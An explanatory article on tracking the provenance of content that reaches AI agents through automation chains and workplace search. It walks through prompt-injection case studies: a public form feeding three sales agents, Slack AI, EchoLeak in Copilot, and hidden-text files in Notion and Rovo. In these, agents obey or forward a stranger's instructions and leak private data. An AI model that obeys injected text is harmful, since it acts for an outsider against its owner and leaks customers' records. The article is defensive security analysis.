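# Tracking the provenance of content that reaches AI agents through automation chains

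## How text written by outsiders reaches an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that send email, edit files or make payments. Much of the text it works on, such as customer messages, shared documents and spreadsheet rows added by web forms, comes from people other than its owner. Several automatic steps may have moved or reworked that text before the agent reads it. This series of steps is an automation chain, and each step that receives content and passes it on is a hop. Provenance is a record of where content came from, who handled it and what they changed. Without this record, an agent can act on a stranger's sentence as if its owner had typed it.

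### One stream of text

A model's context is all the text available to it when it decides what to do next, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label one stretch as the user's words and another as a tool's output, and they train models to rank the roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model may use information from tool output but must never follow commands in it.

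But the tags are just more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking.

Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Websites would paste a visitor's entry into a command written in SQL, the standard database language, so a visitor who typed SQL could make the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the entry separately so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token and don't distinguish data from instructions. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness completely, and advises developers to design their systems on the assumption that the model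 is "inherently confusable".

Ye and colleagues measured how well role tags determine the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to identify the tag. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations. They then ran the probe on text that sounded like a user's but was inside tool tags. For one model, it assigned an average probability of 87.6% to user text and 9.3% to tool output.

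The same measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. That is only a correlation, but in a related experiment the researchers used text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they removed the characteristic style and kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Models therefore seem to identify the source of text largely by its style, although the tags are meant to indicate it.

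### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, someone with no authority to instruct an agent places instructions in content the agent will read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. This distinguishes the attack from jailbreaking, in which users try to persuade a model to break its own rules.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. At first most people pictured the attacker as the chatbot's user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which the text comes from somebody else, and named them "indirect prompt injection". An attacker can leave text on a web page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, email it to an assistant that processes mail automatically, or get a user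 to copy and paste it. In one of their tests, text invisible to a human reader on an open web page affected the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser. They also warned that an assistant that can read and send email could spread an injection from one mailbox to the next.

None of this requires access to the system under attack. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, where an applicant only has to submit a CV with hidden text. Criminals have started to use the technique in email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages that contained hidden instructions and were designed to work on AI assistants as well as people.

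The damage an injection can do depends on what else the agent can access and do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together make data theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. One of Willison's examples is a tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub, built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. That server alone could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and propose changes in a way that exposed the private material. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison notes that vendors have mostly blocked the way to send data out, but each fix covers only one product and does little for a user who connects one company's mailbox tool to another company's browser.

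The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do harm without any private data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two broader terms from software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The usual sinks are tools that send, delete, pay or publish, which can be called "sensitive tools". OpenAI adds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. Filters for malicious input usually miss these attacks, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie.

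Models have still become much better at resisting prompt injection. In September 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* that no agentic system was secure against these attacks. Three months later, OpenAI conceded that the problem is unlikely ever to go away entirely (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, Schneier still thought general prevention impossible but saw real progress on specific cases, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The post quotes Anthropic's figures from a benchmark of indirect injections, in which an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 5.5, reports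 similar or better results on every injection test it covers.

These rates are hard to apply to a real mailbox because they depend so much on who wrote the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own results. Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and on 3.77% of those hidden in content that agents process. Two other GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, did slightly better on the hidden attacks, failing on 3.32% and 2.94%. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, the order is reversed. After fifteen attempts, Terra's failure rate was 30.4% and Luna's was 43.9%, both much higher than Sol's.

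Repeated attempts also raise the risk. On that benchmark, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%, so the successes seem to cluster in certain test cases, and the risk grows more slowly than it otherwise would. But someone with access to a public form can submit it far more than fifteen times, so it matters who can write into an agent's context and how many people can.

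### Counting the possible writers

The possible writers of a source are all the people able to put text into it. An agent's context usually draws on several sources, and anyone who can write into one of them can write into the context. The possible writers of the context are therefore the union of the writers of every source. If W stands for a set of possible writers and the agent reads sources s₁ to sₙ:

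W(context) = W(s₁) ∪ W(s₂) ∪ … ∪ W(sₙ)

Text that a program or a model derives from other text, such as a summary or a merged table, inherits the writers of all its inputs. It also gains whoever controls the step that made it, since that person can change the template, the prompt or the code. For a text d that a step f makes from inputs x₁ to xₖ:

W(d) = W(x₁) ∪ … ∪ W(xₖ) ∪ controllers(f)

Neither formula ever removes anybody, so from hop to hop the set can only stay the same or grow. This makes it an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. A step that counts the rows in a spreadsheet and outputs the number lets outsiders change the number, but it doesn't let them write a sentence. (Time also counts. Revoking an editor's access leaves what the editor already wrote in place.)

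In a hypothetical company with 12 employees, the office manager sets up an agent that can send email and gives it three things to read.

| Source | People the settings show | People who can put text into it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning document | 12 editors | The 12 editors |
| Spreadsheet of enquiries | 3 of the same 12 | Those 3, and anyone who opens the public form that fills it |
| Mailbox that accepts only internal mail | The same 12 | The 12, and anyone who writes to the public address that a rule forwards there |

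The office manager checks the settings of each source, sees no names from outside the company, and counts 12 writers. This count misses outside writers, whose number has no limit, because the settings list only accounts with permission to edit, while the form and the forwarding rule add text from people who have no account.

If the agent saves a daily summary in the planning document, everyone who can write to the agent's context becomes a possible writer of the document. The number of possible writers is then unlimited, although the document's settings still show 12 names. A second agent that reads only the planning document is now exposed to text from strangers two hops away. In a real sales workflow with a similar structure, a public web form fed three agents in a row.

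The office manager can use the count to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Combined with the union rule, this leaves an agent with only the privileges that all its possible writers share. The office agent could then do only what the company would let an anonymous stranger do, which excludes sending mail from the manager's account.

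This safety rule is hard to fault, but it makes the agent nearly useless for the job its owner intended. A less drastic system would work out which parts of the context each action depended on, and restrict the action only when strangers' text influenced it. That requires knowing more about each piece of text than who could have written it.

### Four questions about a piece of text

People tend to run several different questions together when they ask whether content is trustworthy:

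- Who wrote this?
- Who handled it?
- Was it changed?
- May it influence an action?

Suppose an email from a supplier's account arrives at the company's public address, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. The supplier may have written it, or someone else using the account may have. Mail servers and a forwarding rule pass it along, and one server makes a harmless change by adding a banner that marks it as external mail. Whether the email should be allowed to influence an action depends on the action. The company may be happy for its agent to answer the email, but it would be foolish to let the agent redirect a payment because of it.

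Knowing who wrote a text and whether it was altered doesn't settle whether an agent may act on it. A fraudster can send mail from a domain they own, and it will pass every check on authorship and alteration. A colleague's summary of a long report may not keep a single sentence of the original, yet the owner may be happy for the agent to act on it. The recorded author may also not be the person who wrote the text. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into the planning document, the document's history will name the employee.

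Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organize *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of 71 works, around the distinction between what influenced an action and what would justify it. They define execution provenance as a structured record of the documents, tool outputs, stored memories and messages in an agent's run, the steps that used them, and the relations among them. They note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, a log that accurately shows how the supplier's email led to a payment helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't make the payment legitimate. They also found little reporting of tamper-protected records, so it is often unclear whether the log itself was changed. This finding applies to the systems they reviewed, since their corpus is curated and not exhaustive.

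### Hashes, signatures, attestations and trust labels

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of content. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one comma produces a completely different result. It is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, so anyone who has the original's hash can compute the hash of the copy that arrived and check whether the copy is identical. A mismatch doesn't show whether a change was harmless or malicious, since the hash changes both when a mail server adds a line break and when a thief swaps an account number. The hash also has to travel by a route the attacker doesn't control, because otherwise whoever replaces the text can replace the hash too.

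Digital signatures deal with that last problem. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes a hash of the content and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly this content, but linking the key to a person or company requires a separate directory or certificate. A signature also doesn't prove authorship, since mail servers sign messages written by others. It stays valid wherever the content is copied, so a genuine instruction from last March will still verify if somebody pastes it into an agent's context today, unless the signed content includes a date and an intended recipient and the receiving software checks them.

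An attestation is a signed statement about how a person or program produced or handled a piece of content. A file converter might attest that it took in a file with one hash, ran a certain version of its code, and put out a file with another hash. If every hop in a chain does this, a checker can match each hop's output to the next hop's input and notice when a link is missing. This helps show who handled the content and what they did to it, which a signature on the finished file can't do. But a signature verifies even if the statement it covers is false. Somebody who has taken over the converter can attest to a clean conversion that never happened, so anyone relying on the chain has to trust that every signer is honest and secure.

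A trust label marks whether content came from a source allowed to influence the agent's actions. Security researchers call this an integrity label and distinguish it from a confidentiality label, which marks who may see the content. A public web page, for example, is untrusted but not secret. Label propagation, or taint tracking, determines an output's label from the labels of its inputs. Under the usual, cautious rule, one untrusted input makes the whole output untrusted. This is the union rule reduced to a single bit, which records whether any possible writer is outside the trusted group but not who the writers are.

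A label has an effect only if something acts on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* describes delimiters and role labels inside the prompt as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, and warns of labels that are "merely decorative". Ordinary software placed between the model and its tools can enforce labels more reliably, because it can look up the label and refuse a payment regardless of the model's output. Microsoft's FIDES is a working system of this kind. But the software still depends on whoever assigned the label. If the office manager had marked the spreadsheet of enquiries as trusted because its settings showed three employees, a stranger's entry in the public form would have passed every later check.

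## A public web form that fed a chain of three sales agents

In October 2025, the security company PromptArmor built a sales workflow that began with a public web form and ended with an agent that could send email. It then filled in the form as an outsider might, and the workflow emailed it customer records. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes the test step by step.

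Agent Builder, which OpenAI had launched only days earlier, was a visual tool for connecting several agents into one workflow. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) presents it as a canvas on which people drag steps into place and connect them. PromptArmor chose Agent Builder because it expected many users to be people without technical training, such as salespeople, who might not know that a form response can contain instructions for an agent.

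### From the form to the outgoing email

The workflow had three agents. A form agent read Google Form responses from a Google spreadsheet, using an MCP tool from Zapier, a service that connects different companies' applications. A Salesforce agent fetched the past week's new contacts from Salesforce, a database where companies keep customer records. An email agent received both agents' results and could write to prospects through Gmail and create new contacts in Salesforce.

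PromptArmor put instructions for the email agent into a form response. The table follows that response through the chain.

| Step | What was known about the text's origin | What the next step received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Form | An outsider had typed it into a public form | The answers, in a spreadsheet |
| Spreadsheet, read through Zapier | It was a response to the form | The text, as the result of a tool call |
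| Form agent | It came from the form and contained an injected instruction | The same text, word for word |
| Salesforce agent | It came from the previous agent, and the customer records came from Salesforce | The text and the records together |
| Email agent | It came from earlier steps in the company's own workflow | An email containing the records, sent to the outsider |

When the text was submitted through the form, it clearly came from outside the company. Zapier then fetched it through a connection that the company had authorised, just as it would fetch an internal document. Once the Salesforce agent had added its records, the stranger's text and confidential data were in the same input, with no enforced label on either. Under the union rule, anyone who could open the form was a possible writer of the email agent's context. The email went out under the name Marissa Johnson, although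 a stranger had in effect dictated it.

A single malicious response could also have affected multiple runs. The form agent could read all the responses each time the workflow started, so the malicious text would have stayed available until somebody deleted it.

PromptArmor designed both the workflow and the attack for this demonstration, and it reports that the attack worked without saying how many attempts it made. The demonstration proves that the route exists, but it doesn't show how often real attackers use it or how often they would succeed. PromptArmor says it has seen companies build similar workflows without human approval, but it gives no numbers, and it sells monitoring for this kind of risk. AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder*, an entry in a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists no known incidents, but it also lists no third-party testing, so the lack of incidents isn't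 very reassuring.

### Passing on an instruction without obeying it

PromptArmor published parts of the reasoning that the form agent wrote before its answer. In them, the agent called the instruction a social engineering attempt and decided not to act on it. It then reasoned that it could keep processing the response normally as long as it didn't carry out the request itself, so it passed the instruction on verbatim.

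The form agent treated text from a tool as information and didn't obey it, which is good behaviour by the usual standard. A benchmark that counts only whether an agent obeys would have scored this as a successful defence. But the refusal didn't hinder the attacker, because PromptArmor had set the form agent up to read form responses, and the email tool belonged to a different agent. The instruction only had to reach the email agent, which judged the same text separately and wrongly obeyed it.

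Suppose that two agents handle a text before it reaches the one with the email tool, and that each recognises 90% of injected instructions. If both withhold whatever they recognise, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the instructions get through. If both recognise the instructions but forward them anyway, 100% get through, and adding more agents of the same sort doesn't help. (The 1% is optimistic in any case, because agents that run on the same model will tend to miss the same attacks.)

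Forwarding the text has some merit, because an agent whose job is to retrieve form responses should retrieve them accurately. If it quietly deleted anything suspicious, it would sometimes discard a genuine enquiry, and it would also destroy the evidence of an attack. A better design would let the agent hold the response back and alert a person. Adding a written warning to the output seems weaker, because the email agent would have to give the warning more weight than the text beside it, and the attacker can write reassurances into that text.

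PromptArmor also tried placing a model-based filter just before the email agent, and the filter missed the instruction too.

### What a label on the form response would have changed

A trust label doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Ordinary software could have labelled every form response as untrusted when Zapier's tool returned it, and stored the label outside the text, where neither the sender nor a model could edit it. The label would then have followed the text through the form agent and the Salesforce agent, however they assessed the content, and software such as Microsoft's FIDES could have stopped the email or asked a person before sending it. A more detailed scheme might count the untrusted hops behind a text, but a single bit would have been enough here.

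This workflow exists to answer strangers, so every run that handles a form response would have the untrusted label. A strict rule would block every reply along with the attack. The company would have to approve each email by hand or find a narrower rule.

It could also have the email agent handle each form response in a separate run, with no access to other customers' records. The form responses and the Salesforce contacts were two lists of people to write to, and the agent had no obvious need to see both at once. With separate runs, the injected instruction could still have produced a strange email, but there would have been no records to put in it. A confidentiality label on the Salesforce data could enforce that separation by stopping any message that drew on the data from going to an outside address.

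Labels would also have to persist when content is stored. The email agent could create contacts in Salesforce, and the Salesforce agent looked for new contacts from the past week. If the email agent copied text from a form response into a new contact, the next run could retrieve the outsider's words as part of a company record. A system that labelled everything from Salesforce as trusted would then mislabel them. To prevent this, the label would have to stay attached to the contact inside Salesforce, or the software would have to treat any field the workflow can fill as untrusted.

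### OpenAI's advice and its current tools

According to PromptArmor, OpenAI acknowledged that workflows made with Agent Builder could be vulnerable to prompt injection even with its protections turned on. OpenAI recommended that users keep a person in the loop, use recent models, add its filters, and keep untrusted text out of the developer's instructions. It also recommended structured outputs, which make an agent return its answer in fixed fields. These limit what an outsider can pass down the chain, because a field that accepts only a number or a choice from a list can't hold an instruction, though a free-text field for the customer's message still can.

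PromptArmor objected that this advice leaves preventing attacks to users who may not understand them. In OpenAI's defence, the relevant control was available and documented. OpenAI's *Node reference*, which describes the building blocks of Agent Builder, illustrates the human approval step with a workflow that requires approval before it sends an email. PromptArmor left approval out because people build these workflows "for the explicit purpose of taking themselves out of the loop". That seems a fair description of why people automate, so a safeguard that depends on their attention will often be missing.

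Approval might well have stopped this leak, since anyone who read the outgoing message would have seen other customers' details in it. Approval is less reliable when the harm is harder to see. Zenity Labs' *Analyzing The Security Risks of OpenAI's AgentKit* points out that people approve unsafe actions when they are tired, or when the request is too vague or technical for them to understand.

OpenAI shut down Agent Builder on November 30, 2026, according to its *Migrate from Agent Builder*, which directs users either to the Agents SDK, a code library, or to Workspace Agents, which people create in ChatGPT by describing what they want. Agents still do this kind of sales work. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a Lead Outreach Agent that researches people who have made enquiries, drafts emails to them and updates the customer database. OpenAI's own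 sales team uses an agent that leaves its drafts in a salesperson's inbox.

Workspace Agents ask for approval by default before they send, edit, post or delete anything in a connected app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says an agent's builder may be able to change this to "Never ask", depending on the app. Builders can also restrict particular actions, such as allowing email only to one domain. That limit would suit an agent that writes to colleagues, but it's a poor fit for sales, because a new customer could have any address and the attacker looks like a new customer. The restrictions also don't filter what an app returns, so a malicious form response would still reach the agent.

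Administrators can also get detailed logs. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists records of each run, each call to a connected app and each use of memory, in files that nobody can alter. An investigator might be able to use these logs to trace a leaked email back to a form response. But the controls in the overview govern who may use an agent, which apps it can reach and what it may do there. None of them labels content by its origin or carries such a label from one step to the next.

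OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in the Agents SDK, checks on input run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on output run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Both could miss the attack in a chain like PromptArmor's, because the form response arrives through a tool call after the initial input is checked, and the email leaves through another tool call before there is a final answer to check. The guide therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the outside effect. A run can also pause there until a person approves the action, even when the call comes from an agent deep in the workflow.

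That advice matches the more general position OpenAI took in March 2026, that designers should limit the damage from manipulation because some of it will succeed. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the worker occasionally, so it uses software to cap the refund amount.

Chains of agents have become easier to build. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a main agent that splits a task among subagents and then combines their results. Each subagent has its own context, but its findings can still carry untrusted text to the main agent. If a subagent declines to obey a hostile page but quotes it in its findings, the main agent is in the same position as PromptArmor's email agent.

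### Content that borrows a platform's good name

In the sales workflow, a stranger's text reached the agent without information about its origin. Attackers can also use an automation platform to make their content appear to come from a more trustworthy source than it does. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported emails that did this between October 2025 and March 2026 using n8n, which, like Zapier, connects applications and AI models.

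Anyone can register for a free n8n developer account and receive a subdomain under n8n's web address. The account holder can then create a webhook, a link that starts a workflow when requested and returns the result. If a person clicks the link in an email, the browser displays the result as a page from n8n. In one campaign, the email claimed to share a Microsoft OneDrive folder. The page behind the link downloaded a program from a different server, but to the browser the download appeared to come from n8n. The program installed an altered version of a remote-management tool. Other senders put n8n links in invisible images to tell who had opened a message.

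As Talos puts it, webhooks "mask the source of the data they deliver". The domain name correctly showed that n8n ran the server, but not who had written the workflow or where the workflow fetched its content. Anyone who opens an account can put a page on n8n's domain, so n8n's reputation is poor evidence about any one page.

Unlike PromptArmor, Talos observed real attacks. It found that the volume of emails containing n8n webhook links was about 686% higher in March 2026 than in January 2025. That volume includes harmless emails. Talos attributes only part of the rise to abuse and gives no absolute numbers. The attacks targeted people using browsers and email programs, so they don't show how often agents receive similarly disguised content. However, an agent that trusted content because it came from n8n's domain would be making the same mistake.

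Talos advises against blocking the whole domain because that would disrupt legitimate work. It suggests raising an alert when a computer contacts an automation platform that isn't part of the organisation's authorised workflows. A company could apply a similar rule to an agent, and let it accept n8n content only from the company's own subdomain. The subdomain is a better check than the main domain because it identifies the account as well as the platform. But if the company's own workflow forwards responses from a public form, the approved subdomain will deliver text from strangers. PromptArmor's email agent received instructions written by an outsider, even though they came from another agent in the same company's workflow.

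## Shared pages, chat channels and company-wide search

PromptArmor's sales workflow had a fixed route, so anyone who inspected it could have seen that a public form fed the email agent. Workplace assistants such as Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Notion AI and Atlassian's Rovo instead search the company's chats, mail and documents each time an employee asks a question, and put what they find into the model's context. The people who may have written that content therefore change from one question to the next, and the employee usually doesn't know who they are.

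### Permission to read and permission to write

These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for passages relevant to a question and gives both to the model. To make the search fast, many systems build an index in advance. A program splits every message, page and file into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers, so the software can then compute an embedding for the question and look for the closest matches.

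One search can cover many sources. Copilot draws on the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Rovo works across Atlassian's own products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds shared pages. It can also connect to other companies' services, and *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) puts the number of supported platforms at more than 50.

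The usual safeguard is a check on reading rights. Atlassian tells customers on its community forum that Rovo can access only what the user can already see. If R(d) is the set of people allowed to read a document d, then for a user u who asks a question q, the assistant may retrieve

D(u, q) = {d : d is relevant to q, and u ∈ R(d)}

By the union rule, the possible writers of the context are the user and everyone in W(d) for each retrieved document. The condition doesn't include W(d), so a document passes the check no matter who wrote it.

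A source that few people can read can even be one that many people can write to, and vice versa. Only one employee can read a personal mailbox, but anyone who knows the address can send mail to it. The whole company can read the staff handbook, but perhaps only two people can edit it. Restricting who can read a source limits what an attacker could steal through the assistant, but it doesn't stop strangers from sending mail to the mailbox.

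The relevance condition doesn't exclude strangers' messages either, because strangers can choose what to write about. Ravia's team wrote one email covering several topics employees often ask about, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

### A channel with one member

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how one member of a workspace could use Slack AI to steal another member's secrets. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions for Slack AI there. The victim had saved an API key, a credential that lets software log in to a service, in a private channel that nobody else could read. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the private note and the attacker's post. Its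 answer contained a link that seemed to be for logging in again, but clicking it sent the key to the attacker.

The victim had good reason to think they were searching their own notes. They had never joined the attacker's channel, which Slack showed only to people who searched for it. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but it cited only the private channel. In another of PromptArmor's tests, it did cite the attacker's post, so its citations were inconsistent.

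Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient. It replied that all members can search and view messages in public channels whether or not they have joined them, and that "this is intended behavior". Slack was right about who can read public channels, but its reply did not address PromptArmor's complaint that a stranger's post in one could steer an answer built from the victim's private notes.

Slack announced a patch a day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. PromptArmor based those findings on its own tests and named no real victims.

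The attacker in this case needed an account in the workspace. But on August 14, 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that someone without an account could now carry out the attack through a PDF that an employee downloaded and then uploaded to Slack. It didn't try this because it had finished testing before the change.

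### One email from outside

An outsider could add content directly to Copilot's sources by email. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker sent an employee one ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email alongside internal files and followed the email's instructions to send sensitive data out. The attack also had to get past several of Microsoft's filters on incoming text and outgoing links.

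Aim called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click anything. Accounts differ slightly on what the victim does have to do. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Copilot scans email in the background. Ravia describes Copilot retrieving the email when the employee asks it something, as do Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, so the employee has to use Copilot but never has to open the email.

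The employee thought they were asking about internal matters, and the answer didn't mention the email. Ravia writes that any outside sender could have done this and that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented it. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the earlier conversation and any files it had fetched.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The email's author couldn't open any company files, but Copilot could open them on the employee's behalf. The permission check worked as designed but didn't prevent the leak, because the employee was allowed to read every file Copilot opened.

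Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, and Aim published its research on June 11. Gruss told Goldman that the delay was very long for a flaw of this kind, partly because Microsoft's teams had to learn about a new type of problem. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers and that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. It did work on a real product, but only Aim's researchers are known to have used it. It was also less new than the word "first" suggests. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta.

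### Files that users bring in themselves

Outsiders can also get their text into a workspace through employees who upload it. Notion, a workspace for shared documents and databases, introduced agents with version 3.0 in September 2025. Almost immediately, Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity showed that a PDF could make an agent leak data. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes the file as a fake customer feedback report with hidden instructions. When the user uploaded it and asked for a summary, the agent collected confidential client data from the workspace and sent it out through its web search tool.

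Notion responded within days. It improved its detection of instructions hidden in attachments and began asking users for approval before an agent opened a suspicious or model-generated link.

In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Notion AI* described an approval request that came too late. The user uploaded a job applicant's CV and asked Notion AI to update a hiring tracker. Notion asked whether the user trusted an outside website, which suggested that refusing would prevent any harm. But by then Notion had saved the edit, and the user's browser had sent the tracker's contents, including salary expectations and comments on candidates, to an attacker.

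PromptArmor had reported this on December 24 through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other firms. HackerOne's staff closed the report as not applicable before it reached Notion's own team. When PromptArmor published its findings on January 7, Notion contacted it and deployed a fix that night. Both Notion cases were demonstrations by researchers, with no reported victims.

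Notion uses a model to scan uploaded files for hostile instructions. According to PromptArmor, the scan didn't appear to cover web pages, Notion pages or connected sources such as Notion Mail. The protection therefore depended on how text entered the workspace. If a recruiter pasted the text of an applicant's CV into a page instead of uploading the file, it apparently wasn't scanned.

The Rovo case is similar. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 2026) describes an attack in which a user uploads a guide to managing a backlog and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo send tickets and Confluence pages to an attacker's website. The attack worked even with Rovo's web search switched off, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening web addresses. A user who returned to the chat later would see ordinary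 suggestions about the tickets and no sign of the leak.

PromptArmor demonstrated only the upload, but it lists support tickets and connected services as other routes. If support tickets work, any customer who can file one could get text to the agent without an employee uploading anything.

The Hacker News (2026) reasonably disputes PromptArmor's description of the attack as zero-click, because the user has to give Rovo the hostile file and then ask for something. PromptArmor says it told Atlassian about the attack on May 23, received a case number, followed up twice and heard nothing more. On August 8, The Hacker News found no update to PromptArmor's report and could not confirm a fix. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis Threat Labs, which found a separate flaw in Rovo, reported an attack on a real organisation, though The Hacker News points out that this doesn't prove there were none.

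Varonis's own finding, which it named RovoBlast, was that a link could fill in Rovo's chat box, so an employee who clicked it submitted the attacker's words as their own request. Atlassian fixed this on July 8, though neither firm says whether the fix affected hostile files. Mascellino reports that nothing marked the session as having started from an outside link. A system that treated everything in the user's prompt as trusted would have accepted the attacker's words, so a record of origin has to cover the chat box as well as the documents.

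### What these products record about origin

Workplace software already records a lot about who wrote what, though each kind of record is incomplete. For example, Notion and Confluence keep version histories, and Slack marks guest accounts.

| Record | What it identifies | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page owner | The person responsible for the page | Everyone else who wrote on it |
| Last editor | The account that saved the latest change | The authors of the rest |
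| Version history | The account behind each change | Where that person got the text |
| Guest status | Accounts that belong to outsiders | Outside text that an employee uploads or pastes |
| External-sender flag | Email from an outside address | Outside text that arrives in a colleague's email |

These records would clearly have caught a case in only one of the four products, where an external-sender flag would have identified the EchoLeak email. In Slack, the attacker was an ordinary member of the workspace, so guest status might not have revealed anything. In the Notion and Rovo demonstrations, the victim's own account uploaded the hostile file. A rule that trusted files from the user's own account would have let all three through.

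Even a good record can go unused. Microsoft had the sender's address for the EchoLeak email, but Copilot still combined the email with internal files. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. If so, Copilot comes closest of the four products to having a policy based on who wrote a text.

Notion's published controls mostly concern who can read or share content. Notion's *Custom Agents security features* describes warnings before someone shares an agent that can read private pages, limits on who can extend its connections, and a menu that lists which agents can open a page. These agents have their own permissions, so a person may learn through an agent what is on pages they can't open themselves. None of the listed controls depends on who wrote a page. *Notion AI Agent Security Risks*,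 by the security company Adversa AI, similarly finds no integrity verification on the content that feeds the agent's context.

Outside developers can connect their own agents to Notion through MCP, and Notion tells them to treat everything its tools return as untrusted. This is sensible advice because the results can include Slack threads, Google Drive files and emails. But developers who follow it would treat a colleague's page the same way as a stranger's email.

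Notion asks users to consider whether an uploaded file comes from a trusted person or source. A recruiter knows that a CV comes from a stranger, but has to read it anyway. The software could use that knowledge, but the advice gives the recruiter no way to pass it on.

One of Notion's rules does check where a web address came from. If a Custom Agent generates an address that wasn't in the user's original prompt, it pauses and asks for confirmation. Like a trust label, this rule doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. PromptArmor identified the lack of such a check as the weakness in Rovo, whose tool would open any address the agent had put together. The rule would still fail against a link like RovoBlast's, which puts the attacker's address in the prompt itself.

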